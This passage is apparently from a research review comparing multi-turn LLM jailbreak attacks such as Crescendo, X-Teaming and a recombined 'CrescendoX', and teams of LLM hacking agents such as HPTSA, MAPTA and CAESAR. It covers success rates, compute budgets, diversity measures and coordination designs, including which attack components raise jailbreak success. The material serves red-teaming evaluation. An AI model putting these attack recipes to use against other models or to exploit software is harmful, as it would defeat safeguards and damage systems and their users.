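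The cap on exchanges creates a similar problem. Crescendo repeats a turn only after a refusal, whereas X-Teaming, as MT-JailBench implements it, repeats a turn up to three times or until the score beats its previous best. With ten exchanges, X-Teaming can use eight on its first two turns and run out before reaching the harmful request. With 20, it can always complete five turns.

Zhang and colleagues capped attacks at 20 exchanges in a later experiment, still without restarts. X-Teaming then beat Crescendo on GPT-4o (81.8% against 78.6%), GPT-5 (32.7% against 25.2%) and Llama-3-70B (74.2% against 68.6%), and lost only on Llama-3-8B. With ten exchanges and the same judge, Crescendo had led on three of these four targets. Some of the change may be noise, since Crescendo's rate on Llama-3-70B was 4.4 points lower with 20 exchanges than with 10. Still, results at a single cap are not enough to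 call either attack the winner.

Of the 21 targets in that experiment, Crescendo did better on 13 and X-Teaming on 8, with average success rates of 55.5% and 50.7%. Nearly half of the gap between these averages comes from two Claude models. Crescendo succeeded on 30.8% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21.4% against Claude Haiku 4.5, while X-Teaming managed 3.1% and 0.6%.

The quality of the implementation can matter more than the number of attackers. Crescendo scored 46% on GPT-4o in X-Teaming's original results, but Zhang and colleagues' version of it scored between 74% and 79% on the same model. Rahman and colleagues note that Crescendo's code was not public when they wrote, so anyone comparing against it had to rebuild it or reuse a published figure.

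*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to rebuild five attacks, first from the papers alone and then with the official code as well. Adding the code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. The gain was about 5 points for simple template-based attacks and nearly 49 points for one complicated multi-turn attack. Some of the five were chosen because their results had differed most from the published ones, so the average may overstate the usual effect. Even so, a poorly rebuilt baseline could account for much of the 48-point lead over Crescendo that X-Teaming originally reported on GPT-4o.

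### Recombining the parts

MT-JailBench can also swap one part of an attack for the corresponding part of another, which helps show where a team's advantage comes from. Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo, used GPT-4o as the target and allowed 20 exchanges. They replaced the part that writes messages, then the part that revises them, then the rule for continuing or retrying, keeping the best version after each stage.

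Replacing Crescendo's message writer with one from any other attack lowered the success rate substantially, while changing the reviser or the retry rule had a smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming do well because they write each message after seeing the target's last reply. The other three attacks prepare their messages in advance and revise them only when something goes wrong. A single attacker can adapt to each reply just as well as a team can, so this strength doesn't depend on dividing the work.

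The best combination, CrescendoX, uses Crescendo's writer with X-Teaming's reviser and retry rule. It averaged 71.0% across the 21 targets and beat both Crescendo and X-Teaming on 19 of them. Against Llama 4 Scout, CrescendoX reached 89.9%, compared with 64.8% for Crescendo and 59.8% for X-Teaming. The two exceptions were the Claude models, on which plain Crescendo did better. Zhang and colleagues chose the parts using only GPT-4o, so success on so many other models is good evidence that the combination was not just tuned to one target. However, they used the same set of requests throughout.

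CrescendoX has no planner but keeps X-Teaming's optimiser, which criticises weak messages, so it is still a small team. The result fits the PLAGUE and JPRO experiments, in which written criticism also helped. It suggests that X-Teaming's optimiser is more useful than its planner when there is time for only one conversation.

It is less clear that the critic needs to be a separate agent, because CrescendoX also retries more often than Crescendo. Both attacks are capped at 20 exchanges, but a Crescendo conversation that meets no refusals ends after five, while CrescendoX can use all 20 by retrying replies that don't improve its score.

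### Counting the attacker's own work

MT-JailBench limits exchanges with the target but not the tokens that the attacker and judge use in between, so X-Teaming's plan and the several model calls behind each revision don't count towards the budget.

Someone attacking a commercial chatbot may care mostly about how many messages they send, since repeated harmful requests can get their account blocked. But a comparison meant to show that several agents are better than one has to count the agents' internal work too.

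He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, come closer to a full account. They gave 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target, up to 100 per request, and counted calls to the attacker model separately. The ranking depended on the budget. Against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%, but after 100 calls Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Best-of-N has no attacker model and sends randomly altered copies of a request. Over five targets, its success rate with 100 calls averaged 81.3%, compared with 70.3% for TAP and 60.8% for PAIR.

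Repetition did much worse on stronger targets. In a second test with 20 calls per request, Best-of-N succeeded on 7% of requests to GPT-5 and 12% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TAP succeeded on 50% and 43%. TAP needed between 45 and 49 attacker calls per request to do this. Working out a better message clearly helps on such targets, and Best-of-N might need many more random attempts to match it. However, a capable single attacker might do as well as TAP, which is only a borderline team.

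He and colleagues also found that an extra checking step can add attacker calls without raising the success rate. Their attack, ReCode, rewrites a request once before each call to the target. They tested a version with a filter, taken from an earlier method, that sends a rewritten request back if it no longer appears harmful. Across five targets, removing the filter cut the average number of attacker calls from 19.0 to 7.0 and raised the success rate from 77.6% to 81.0%.

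*Fair ASR* covers only single-turn attacks, so it includes neither Crescendo nor X-Teaming. It also counts calls rather than tokens, and a call that writes a ten-step plan can use far more tokens than one that rewrites a sentence.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, put all of the computation on one scale. Running a model with $N$ parameters over $L$ tokens takes roughly $2NL$ arithmetic operations. For an attack that uses only text, the cost of one step is then

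$$c = 2\Big(N_T L_T + N_J L_J + \sum_r N_r L_r\Big),$$

where $T$ is the target, $J$ is the judge, and the sum has one term for each attacking role $r$. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no attack with more than one such role, but the same sum would work for a team.

Which attack looks better can depend on whether queries or computation are counted. On one version of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests within ten queries, while an attack that picks randomly from fixed templates succeeded on 67%. But to reach a 50% success rate, PAIR used 79.9 trillion operations per request, and the template attack used 40.9 trillion. A team would be at a larger disadvantage, because each additional role adds computation to every step in which it acts.

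This method is hard to apply to X-Teaming as published, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the size of GPT-4o, which served as planner and judge. Measuring the budget in tokens or money would be more practical.

Other work from 2026 still measures effort by contact with the target. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) gives every multi-turn method one attempt of at most five turns. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a successful attack less credit the more steps it took, so a success that uses the whole budget counts as 0.8 instead of 1. Neither rule counts a team's internal discussions.

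None of these studies compares an attacker team with a single attacker given the same total tokens or computation, although researchers have run such comparisons outside security. MT-JailBench already has most of what this experiment needs. Researchers could run CrescendoX with its writer and critic in separate contexts, run it again with one model doing both jobs in a single context, and restart plain Crescendo until it had used the same number of tokens.

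## Do teams find more varied weaknesses than single attackers?

Attack success rate (ASR) counts a test case once, however many ways an attacker finds to break it. For a tester who wants to fix the target, fifty rewordings of an attack on one weakness are less useful than attacks on five different weaknesses, because a single fix may stop all fifty.

Variety also matters when developers train a model on successful attacks. Training against ActorAttack did not protect a model from X-Teaming. Rahman and colleagues built a training set from X-Teaming's attacks. Models trained on part of it resisted multi-turn attacks 28.3% better than models trained on ActorAttack's conversations, but that part was roughly nine times larger than the ActorAttack set. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, cites cleaner evidence that, with the number of training examples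 held fixed, models resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks better when the examples covered more skills.

A broad search can miss weaknesses that a narrower one finds. In *AutoPI*, an attacker free to choose its techniques broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When the experimenters restricted the attacker to one technique, it broke the model in 64% of scenarios.

### Measures of variety

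The simplest measures compare wording. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences an attack shares with the others, and *PersonaTeaming* (2026) still bases its main diversity score on it to match earlier work. Embeddings go a little deeper. An embedding model $\phi$ turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For $k$ attacks $p_1,\dots,p_k$, the average pairwise distance is

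$$D=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(1-\cos\big(\phi(p_i),\phi(p_j)\big)\Big).$$

A score of 0 means that the embeddings all point the same way, and a higher score means more variety.

How far apart two attacks are as text doesn't reliably show whether they exploit different weaknesses. Suppose a shop's chatbot may refund up to $100 but doesn't convert foreign currencies before checking the limit. One customer asks for 95 pounds back for a kettle, another complains about a 98-euro tent, and a third tells a long story about a violin bow that cost 90 dinars. The three messages are worded very differently but exploit the same weakness. Now suppose two messages are identical except that the second gives a stranger's order number. The second message could reveal a new weakness if the chatbot doesn't check who placed the order. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) likewise warns that pursuing variety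 in embeddings doesn't necessarily produce different attack styles or kinds of harm.

Another measure is the number of attempts an attacker needs to find $n$ distinct successes on the same request. Failed attacks and repeats both raise this number. The measure requires a rule for when two successes are distinct, such as a cutoff on embedding similarity.

A third measure is the share of test cases that at least one variant of an attack breaks. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, call it union coverage:

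$$\mathrm{UC}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{v\in V}S(v)\right|}{|P|},$$

where $V$ is the set of variants, $S(v)$ is the set of test cases that variant $v$ breaks, and $P$ is the set of all test cases. Union coverage shows how many test cases are vulnerable, but not how many weaknesses are responsible. Five variants could break five requests through the same flaw.

Sorting successes into categories comes closest to measuring what a tester wants. *ASPIRE* (2026) labels each confirmed weakness by its consequence, the method used, and where the attacker placed the malicious text. It calculates the chance that two randomly drawn weaknesses belong to different categories, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share in category $k$. Fifty successes in one category score 0, while one success in each of five categories scores 0.8.

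How varied a set of attacks appears depends on the categories used to sort it. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that its first 500 successful attacks covered all 9 of its risk categories, all 12 of its strategies and, in one of its two settings, more than 95 of the 108 possible combinations. The same attacks could look much less varied under a different list. *AutoPI* notes that studies of variety each use their own set of strategies, which makes their scores hard to compare.

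### How varied are the teams' attacks?

Rahman and colleagues compared ten random X-Teaming plans for each request and found an average embedding distance of 0.702, against 0.278 for ActorAttack, which uses a single attacker. But the two figures come from different kinds of text. For X-Teaming, the researchers embedded each plan's persona, setting and approach; for ActorAttack, they embedded each "actor" connected with the harmful request, paired with its relationship to that request. Two ActorAttack pairs for the same request may look alike partly because both describe a link to the same topic, while two X-Teaming plans can have personas as different as a journalist and a drama teacher.

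Comparing the messages that the attackers sent is fairer. Across three successful messages for each of 40 requests, the average distance was 0.466 for X-Teaming and 0.288 for ActorAttack. X-Teaming still leads, but by much less. Its lead doesn't show that variety requires a team, because X-Teaming's planner is told to produce varied plans and sees its earlier ones, while ActorAttack's single model didn't get the same help.

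Other single attackers score almost as high as X-Teaming for diversity. *OpenRT* (2026), an open toolkit for adversarial testing, scored many attacks on the same scale. X-Teaming scored 0.795, PAIR 0.787 and Crescendo 0.766, while an evolutionary method called EvoSynth scored highest at 0.820. Diversity and success were only loosely related. An attack called Mousetrap scored 0.174 for diversity but succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2, while one of the more diverse attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

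JPRO, the team that attacks with text and images, did best at finding distinct successful attacks. Zhou, Bai and colleagues found that it needed an average of 11.73 attempts to find five distinct attacks that got GPT-4o to comply with a HarmBench request, fewer than any method they compared it with. They counted two attacks as distinct if their similarity was below 0.6 according to CLIP, a model that embeds both images and text. JPRO's first five successes also had the highest average distance from one another, at 0.76.

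The first of these numbers partly reflects JPRO's high success rate. An attack that succeeds twice as often will reach five distinct successes sooner, even if its successes are no more varied. The number is also undefined for any request on which an attack succeeds fewer than five times. JPRO failed on about a third of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, so the average depends on how the experimenters treated these. The distance of 0.76 avoids both problems, but a new character or background in the picture can raise it without any change of tactic.

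A test of defences gives a better idea of how much JPRO's tactics vary. Zhou, Bai and colleagues gave the defender one detector for each of four tactics in JPRO's library. JPRO's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 65.5% to 27.5%, and the relative drop across four targets was between 54% and 58%. Over half of its success therefore depended on tactics that four detectors could block, however different the individual attacks looked. MIRAGE, which follows one fixed pattern, had a relative drop of between 57% and 70% against a detector designed for that pattern. JPRO's variety seems to have protected it only slightly.

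*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) includes a very small experiment comparing a group of attackers with single attackers against an AI agent. One enhanced attacker found five attacks, all of the same type. Three simpler attackers with different settings, running for 60 seconds each, found two attacks of two types, while a single simple attacker with the full 180 seconds found none. One of the three found both attacks and the other two found nothing, so the group's result can't come from working together. It more likely came from that attacker's settings or luck.

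### Repeating one strategy

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attack needs a list of different plans like X-Teaming's. They compared the message-writing parts of X-Teaming and Crescendo, using X-Teaming's revision method and retry rule for both. X-Teaming used a new plan for each run. Crescendo kept the same strategy, but the researchers made its sampling more random so that its conversations would differ.

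Each attack ran 15 times, and each run included only the requests that the attack had not yet broken. Crescendo had most of its successes in the first few runs, while X-Teaming improved more slowly as it worked through its list of strategies. By the end, random variation within Crescendo's single strategy had broken about as many requests as X-Teaming's list.

The messages themselves help explain why. These are the average distances between messages that the same attack sent in different runs, at the same turn and for the same request:

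| Target | Messages compared | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | First turn | 0.216 | 0.244 |
| Llama-3-70B | All turns | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| GPT-4o | First turn | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4o | All turns | 0.185 | 0.192 |

X-Teaming's conversations start out slightly more varied, but most of the difference disappears over the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the conversations converge because they all lead to the same harmful request. X-Teaming's distances are far below the 0.466 that Rahman and colleagues reported, but the two groups used different embedding models and sampled messages differently, so their distances are hard to compare.

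The experiment dropped each request after its first success, so it didn't measure whether an attack could find a second way to succeed on the same request. X-Teaming's plans might expose more weaknesses per request than Crescendo's fixed strategy does, but this design couldn't detect that.

### Changing the settings of one attack

Maple and colleagues measured how many requests an attack misses when testers use only its best settings. They ran PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests with each of its three published instruction templates and with one, two or three rounds of refinement, which makes nine variants. They also tested 36 variants of bijection learning, an attack that uses examples to teach the target a substitution code and then sends the request in that code. The figures are percentages of requests broken:

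| Attack | Target | Best variant | All variants together |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 69 | 88 |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 75 | 93 |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 81 | 100 |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 52 | 85 |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 43 |

In every row, the best variant missed at least 18% of requests that some other variant broke. A developer who tested only that variant would underestimate how vulnerable the model is. All three targets are small open models, so the gaps could differ on stronger ones.

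However, the extra coverage may come from the additional attempts that more variants involve, rather than from their variety. With three rounds of refinement on Mistral-7B, the PAIR templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. If their successes had been independent, together they would have broken 93% of requests, but the actual figure was 88%. With one round, the expected figure was 49% and the actual figure was 48%. These results show no sign that the templates specialise in different requests, which would push the total above the figure expected by chance.

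Running the best template three times might have done worse than 88%, though, because it would probably keep failing on the same requests. Maple and colleagues didn't run this control, so their results can't separate the benefit of different templates from the benefit of trying again.

Bijection learning raises the same doubt. On all three targets, the best variant used a "code" that left every letter unchanged, so it didn't disguise the request. Six variants used this code and differed only in how many teaching examples they included. Together, they succeeded on 95% of requests on Mistral-7B and 83% on Qwen3-0.6B, nearly as many as all 36 variants. Most of the coverage on these two models therefore came from repeating an undisguised request with small changes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same six succeeded on 31%, and variants with a code that changed letters added 12 percentage points, which is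 better evidence that different methods work on different requests.

Even if all of the extra coverage came from variety, it would be variety in how the attackers were configured, which doesn't require a team. A short script can run one attacker with each template in turn, or restrict it to one technique at a time as in *AutoPI*, without sharing information between runs.

### Single attackers designed for variety

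An attacker trained only to succeed tends to repeat itself, because it learns to reuse whatever earns the reward. In 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this by separating the choice of goals from the attack. They had a language model produce thousands of varied goals, each with its own test of success, and then trained a single attacker to achieve them. The language model was not the attacker's teammate, because it finished before the attack began and only supplied goals, as a benchmark's list of requests would.

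During training, the attacker made five attempts at each goal and could see its earlier ones. From the second attempt on, its reward depended on both success and difference from what it had already tried. A new attack on a different topic can still use the same trick, so one version of the reward measured only style. It removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, leaving $\phi_{\text{style}}$, and rewarded attempt $T$ by

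$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\ \cos\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big).$$

Using the maximum means each new attack is compared with the most similar earlier one, so an attacker can't earn a high reward by alternating between two tricks.

The results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo show the trade-off between success and variety. Each figure is an average over ten attempts per goal, so the last column gives the share of attacks that succeeded, not ASR:

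| Attacker | Overall distance | Style distance | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained to attack | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96 |
| Rewarded for novelty (an earlier method) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69 |
| Trained on varied goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89 |
| Also rewarded for differing from its own attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86 |
| Same, with only style compared | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79 |

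The attacker rewarded only for success produced nearly identical attacks. Adding goals and a reward for different styles increased the style distance almost tenfold but reduced successful attacks from 96% to 79%. When one success in ten attempts was enough, the success-only attacker and the attackers rewarded for differing from their own attempts both reached a 100% attack success rate.

But these scores overstate the variety of harms. The attackers rewarded for differing from their own attempts achieved their assigned goal only 3% of the time. Usually they got some other harmful reply that the general safety classifier flagged. The earlier novelty method also produced attacks that looked "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite its higher distance score.

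Attackers can still lose variety as they train. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the average distance between an attacker's attacks on the same behaviour fell to 64% of the untrained attacker's by the end of one training run. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), examined six possible mechanisms, including the judge's scoring and the choice of training examples, but did not claim to establish a single cause.

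In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) get variety from how they write test cases for agents that use tools. GPT-5 first lists specific harmful outcomes, such as leaking a password, within a broad category. It then writes test cases for each outcome one at a time. It is given the cases it has already written, and each new one must involve a different sequence of tools or a different source of harm (the user or material the agent reads). The gain in variety comes at this stage, before a separate model turns the cases into attacks.

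The experimenters generated 30 test cases for each combination of agent and risk category and counted the distinct sequences of tools. When the model wrote all 30 independently, it produced an average of 15.6 distinct sequences. Listing outcomes first raised the average to 18.3, and showing the model its earlier cases raised it to 28.4.

Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues report an overall gain of about 2 times for tool sequences and 2.5 times for harmful outcomes. The gain in outcomes depends on how many outcomes the experimenters ask the model to list. The default list of six could not beat the baseline, whose 30 cases already contained 6.68 distinct outcomes on average. The advantage appeared with longer lists, of up to 15.

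Different tool sequences can expose the same weakness. For example, an agent that leaks a password by both email and chat may have one underlying fault. About 94% of the sequences were still distinct in the attack stage. Most of the gain in tool-sequence variety came from letting one model see what it had already written. X-Teaming's planner can also do this, and so could a single attacker.

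## How do teams of hacking agents coordinate?

A hacking agent reads web pages, program code and the output of every command it runs, which quickly fills its context, whereas a jailbreak team only has to keep track of a conversation. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that read about 347,000 tokens per attack and wrote only about 1,700. In a team, each agent can read just what its own task needs, but the agents then have to pass on what they find, and some of it gets lost.

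Most designs follow one of four patterns or mix several of them:

| Pattern | Who chooses the next step | How findings reach the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Manager and specialists | The manager picks a specialist for each task | Specialists report to the manager |
| Coordinator, workers and validator | The coordinator delegates a task or does it itself | Workers report to the coordinator and use the same computer |
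| Rounds over a shared memory | The roles act in a fixed order | Each role reads the previous role's output and a lasting memory |
| Parallel workers | Each worker decides for itself | Hardly at all |

T Y and Nath (2026) list 11 multi-agent hacking systems in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*. These systems commonly use a supervisor that assigns tasks to workers.

### A manager that launches specialists

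The manager pattern grew out of a single agent's failure. Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a browser, a terminal and a code interpreter, and asked it to exploit 15 publicly known vulnerabilities. It exploited 87% of them within five attempts when given the public description of each. Without the descriptions, it correctly identified five vulnerabilities but exploited only one of them, or 7% of the 15. The researchers suspected that limited context was part of the cause and suggested adding a planner and subagents.

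*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of hacking agents called HPTSA (Hierarchical Planning and Task-Specific Agents). A planner explores the website and decides which kinds of attack to try on which pages. A manager then chooses among six other agents. Four each handle one type of web vulnerability, one uses a standard scanning tool, and one is a generalist. Each of the six has its own instructions and five or six documents about its subject.

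When a specialist finishes, the manager reads the result and either runs that specialist again with more detailed instructions or calls a different one. A specialist that reaches a dead end can stop, whereas a single agent has to notice the dead end itself and try something else with the failed attempt still in its context. Earlier agents did this badly.

In one recorded attack on a website-management program, the manager ran its first specialist three times. The first run gave up early, the second found a flaw other than the one the researchers were testing for, and the third found the right one. The manager then ran a database specialist three times, and each run failed, but together they revealed a promising part of the site. The manager gave a third specialist a narrower task there, and that specialist exploited another vulnerability on its first run.

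Zhu and colleagues tested HPTSA on 14 vulnerabilities in open-source web software. All 14 became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agents received no descriptions of them. HPTSA succeeded in 18% of single attempts and exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities within five attempts.

The main baseline was Fang and colleagues' single GPT-4 agent, also without descriptions of the vulnerabilities. HPTSA's success rate was 4.3 times this agent's on a single attempt, which is the figure often quoted, and 2.0 times within five attempts. The first ratio fits 13 successes in 70 runs for the team and 3 for the single agent. The second fits 6 of the 14 vulnerabilities for the team and 3 for the single agent. With descriptions, the same single agent's success rate within five attempts was about 1.8 times the team's. Two vulnerability scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited nothing.

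One attempt by HPTSA can include many specialist runs (nine in the example above), so comparing success rates per attempt favors the team. But HPTSA cost only about 25% more per attempt ($4.39, compared with $3.52 for the single agent in Fang and colleagues' tests with descriptions, at the same token prices). If the single agent cost about as much without descriptions, each of its successes would have cost around $82, compared with $24 for HPTSA. With the same budget, the single agent could have made about five attempts for every four by HPTSA, which probably wouldn't have been enough to match the team's success rate.

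HPTSA's lead probably reflects more than extra spending, although a difference of three vulnerabilities is small. But the team had other advantages. Its software removed images and styling code from web pages before the agents read them, so the team could do more with the same number of tokens. Its specialist agents also had documents to consult. Without the documents, the team's single-attempt success rate fell by a factor of 2.1, to about 9%. That is still roughly twice the single agent's rate, but the drop suggests that much of the lead came from documents that a single agent could also use.

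Two other ablations tested the team's structure. Replacing the specialists with generic agents again cut the single-attempt rate by a factor of 2.1, and it halved the five-attempt rate to about the single agent's level. Choosing among the specialists at random cut the single-attempt rate by a factor of 13, to about one success in 70 runs, which is worse than the single agent. A specialist in the wrong kind of vulnerability is of little use, so a team of specialists needs a good way to choose among them, but this doesn't show that a generalist needs a manager.

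These results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from a January 2024 version of GPT-4, and two open models running in the same system exploited no vulnerabilities. The argument for using a manager agent was that GPT-4 struggled with long contexts and with switching approaches, and newer models may not have these problems.

### A coordinator with workers and a validator

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes MAPTA, a system in which a coordinator agent forms ideas about where the target might be weak, then either runs commands itself or hands a task to a worker agent. Each worker starts with its own context, so its long logs don't fill the coordinator's context.

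The workers all use the same isolated computer, however. A file, login session or installed tool that one worker leaves there is available to the next, even if nobody mentions it in a message. This avoids some of the information loss from summaries, because a worker can hand over a file instead of describing it. But one worker's mistake can also affect the computer that the others use.

The coordinator delegates far more work on some applications than on others. On one application, the workers processed about 24 times as many tokens as the coordinator, while on another the coordinator processed about seven times as many as the workers.

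When the coordinator finds a suspected vulnerability, it writes a demonstration attack and passes it to the validator. The validator runs the attack and returns a pass or fail with evidence, such as a changed file or data that should have been inaccessible. This is a stronger check than the judging in most jailbreak teams, where a model reads a reply and assesses it. But a real vulnerability may still fail the test because the program is in the wrong state, and the validator may pass an attack that only uses a feature the developers intended.

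MAPTA's coordinator achieved the system's best-known result, 76.9% on the XBOW benchmark of 104 web challenges with hidden strings, by working alone, with no workers or validator. David and Gervais considered one agent enough because the applications were fairly simple, the agent had no source code to read, and recovering the hidden string already proved that the attack had worked.

In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) compared MAPTA with Codex, an ordinary coding agent, running the same GPT-5 model. Codex averaged 67.3% in a single pass through the benchmark, 9.6 points below MAPTA, and solved 77.9% of the challenges in at least one of two passes. The researchers interpret the single-pass gap as the possible contribution of MAPTA's specialised architecture, which they take to include its multi-agent roles.

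The gap is between two single agents. MAPTA's tools and instructions could explain it, but so could the model settings, because David and Gervais used GPT-5 in "high-effort" configurations while Dhakal and colleagues set it to medium effort. Newer models have since raised scores by more than this gap, with Codex averaging 92.3% on GPT-5.5.

David and Gervais used the full team only on ten popular open-source applications, with access to the source code. The team found 19 vulnerabilities in six of them, 14 of high or critical severity, at an average cost of $3.67 per application. No single agent examined the same applications, so the coordinator alone might have found as many.

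### Rounds over a shared memory

*When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes CAESAR (Coordinated Adversarial Execution and Strategic Reasoning), which has five roles: Detective, Strategist, General, Executor and Validator. CAESAR follows a fixed routine instead of having a manager decide which role to call. An ordinary program schedules the work but makes no decisions about the attack.

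At the start of a round, this program opens an empty workspace and gives the roles a frozen copy of the lasting memory. The Detective examines the target and records each piece of evidence with the command that produced it. It sends a summary to the Strategist, which works out several possible attacks. For each attack, the Strategist lists the steps, the resources it will probably need and what the team should see if it is working.

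The General picks one of these plans. It can ask the Strategist for changes, but only a limited number of times, to prevent endless revisions. Executors with different technical specialities then carry out the plan and note any result that differs from what the Strategist expected. The Validator then reads the whole workspace and saves the parts it considers reliable. The program deletes the rest, and the next round starts with the updated memory. The attack ends when it succeeds, when time runs out, or when several rounds in a row produce nothing worth saving.

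The General chooses the plan with the highest value of

$$U=w_1P-\big(w_2C_{\text{tokens}}+w_3C_{\text{time}}+w_4C_{\text{risk}}\big),$$

where $P$ is the plan's estimated chance of success, the three $C$ terms are its estimated costs in tokens, time and risk of detection, and the $w$ terms are weights. It rejects any plan that would exceed the limit on one of these costs, however promising the plan is.

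For example, suppose the use of each resource is measured as a share of its limit, $w_1$ is 1 and the other weights are 0.2. One plan has a 60% chance of success but would use 80% of the tokens, 90% of the time and 50% of the permitted risk. Its value is $0.6-0.2(0.8+0.9+0.5)=0.16$. Another has a 40% chance and would use 20%, 30% and 10%, so its value is $0.4-0.2(0.2+0.3+0.1)=0.28$. The General would try the second plan first because its value is higher, and would still have most of its tokens, time and permitted risk if that plan failed.

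A good choice depends on accurate estimates, which come from records of earlier work in the lasting memory. In the first round, there is little to base them on. The risk term also had little to measure in CAESAR's main test, because no defender was trying to detect the attack. Qi and colleagues don't give the weights they used.

### Why only the Validator may write to memory

Once an agent's guess is in shared memory, other agents can mistake it for a fact. Suppose the Strategist suspects that a program checks passwords in a certain function and saves this as a finding. In the next round, the Detective might look for evidence only there, and the General might give a higher chance of success to any plan that attacks that function. If the guess is wrong, the mistake would shape every later round, and no agent would have a reason to recheck it. T Y and Nath warn that attackers can distort planning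 and tool use over many steps by planting false entries, and an honest mistake would have the same effect.

CAESAR therefore gives only the Validator permission to write to lasting memory. The Validator scores each item $a$ in the workspace by

$$s(a)=\alpha_1\,\mathrm{Rep}(a)+\alpha_2\,\mathrm{Con}(a)+\alpha_3\,\mathrm{Util}(a),$$

where the weights add up to 1. $\mathrm{Rep}$ is 1 if repeating the action gives the same output and 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{Con}$ measures how similar the item is to the closest pattern already in memory, and $\mathrm{Util}$ measures whether it contributed to the outcome of the round. The Validator saves items that score above a threshold, after removing details such as file names so that they can apply more widely.

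In one recorded attack, the team ran 934 commands and collected 982 pieces of evidence. In its final audit, the Validator kept only about a fifth of each as support for the solution.

Because the rule's score is a sum, an item that fails the repetition test can still enter memory if the threshold is below $1-\alpha_1$. The similarity term favours items that resemble those already in memory, so an early mistake could make it easier for similar ones to enter. Every other role relies on the memory, so an error by the Validator reaches all of them.

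### CAESAR's results

Qi and colleagues tested CAESAR on 25 tasks from a 2021 capture-the-flag competition, five each in reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), memory corruption, cryptography, web security and a mixed category. They used four models and ran each task five times, with a one-hour limit per run. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to a single agent running each model.

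With GPT-5, the team's success rate was higher in every category, by between 0.28 in cryptography and 0.40 in memory corruption. Averaging over all 25 tasks gives these shares of successful runs (%):

| Model | CAESAR | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.8 | 9.6 |
| Grok-4 | 35.2 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 29.6 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.2 | 0.8 |

A team of GPT-5 agents reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 88%, compared with 28% for a single agent. An attack counted as successful if at least one of five runs succeeded. The team's lead is much larger than HPTSA's, and Qi and colleagues attribute it to coordination. But the team and the single agent also differed in other important ways.

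One difference is that CAESAR ran its own commands, while a human operator entered the single agent's commands exactly as written and copied back the output without offering any help. Qi and colleagues say the operator was necessary because most current models can't run terminal commands by themselves in an integrated environment. Yet the same four models did so inside CAESAR, and MAPTA's coordinator had already run GPT-5 alone with command-line tools in 2025.

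Each run had only an hour, and the single agent may often have run out of time because of typing by hand. GPT-5's average time per task was between 46 and 65 minutes alone and between 24 and 30 minutes in the team. Nearly half of the single agents' averages, across all four models, are over the one-hour limit, which is puzzling.

The team's memory probably made a bigger difference, because it carried over from one run of a task to the next. The single agent had no such memory. The team's success rate in reverse engineering rose from near zero in the first run to about 80% in the fifth, when the team could draw on notes from four earlier attempts at the same task. Its five runs were therefore not independent attempts.

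The first run is a better test of coordination, because the team had no notes from earlier runs. Qi and colleagues report first-run success rates of near zero in reverse engineering, about 20% in memory corruption and about 40% in web security, or about 3 of the 15 tasks in these categories. The single agent solved an average of 1.8 of the same 15 per run, despite the human typing. The team averaged 7.4 over all five runs, so most of its lead on these tasks appeared only after it had already tried them.

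The ability to learn from earlier attempts would matter in an attack on a system that stays online for weeks. The team's memory did more than store answers for reuse, since the team solved some tasks in one run and failed them in the next. But a single agent can keep notes too. Qi and colleagues could have separated the effect of memory from the effect of teamwork by giving the single agent a memory, or by clearing the team's memory between runs.

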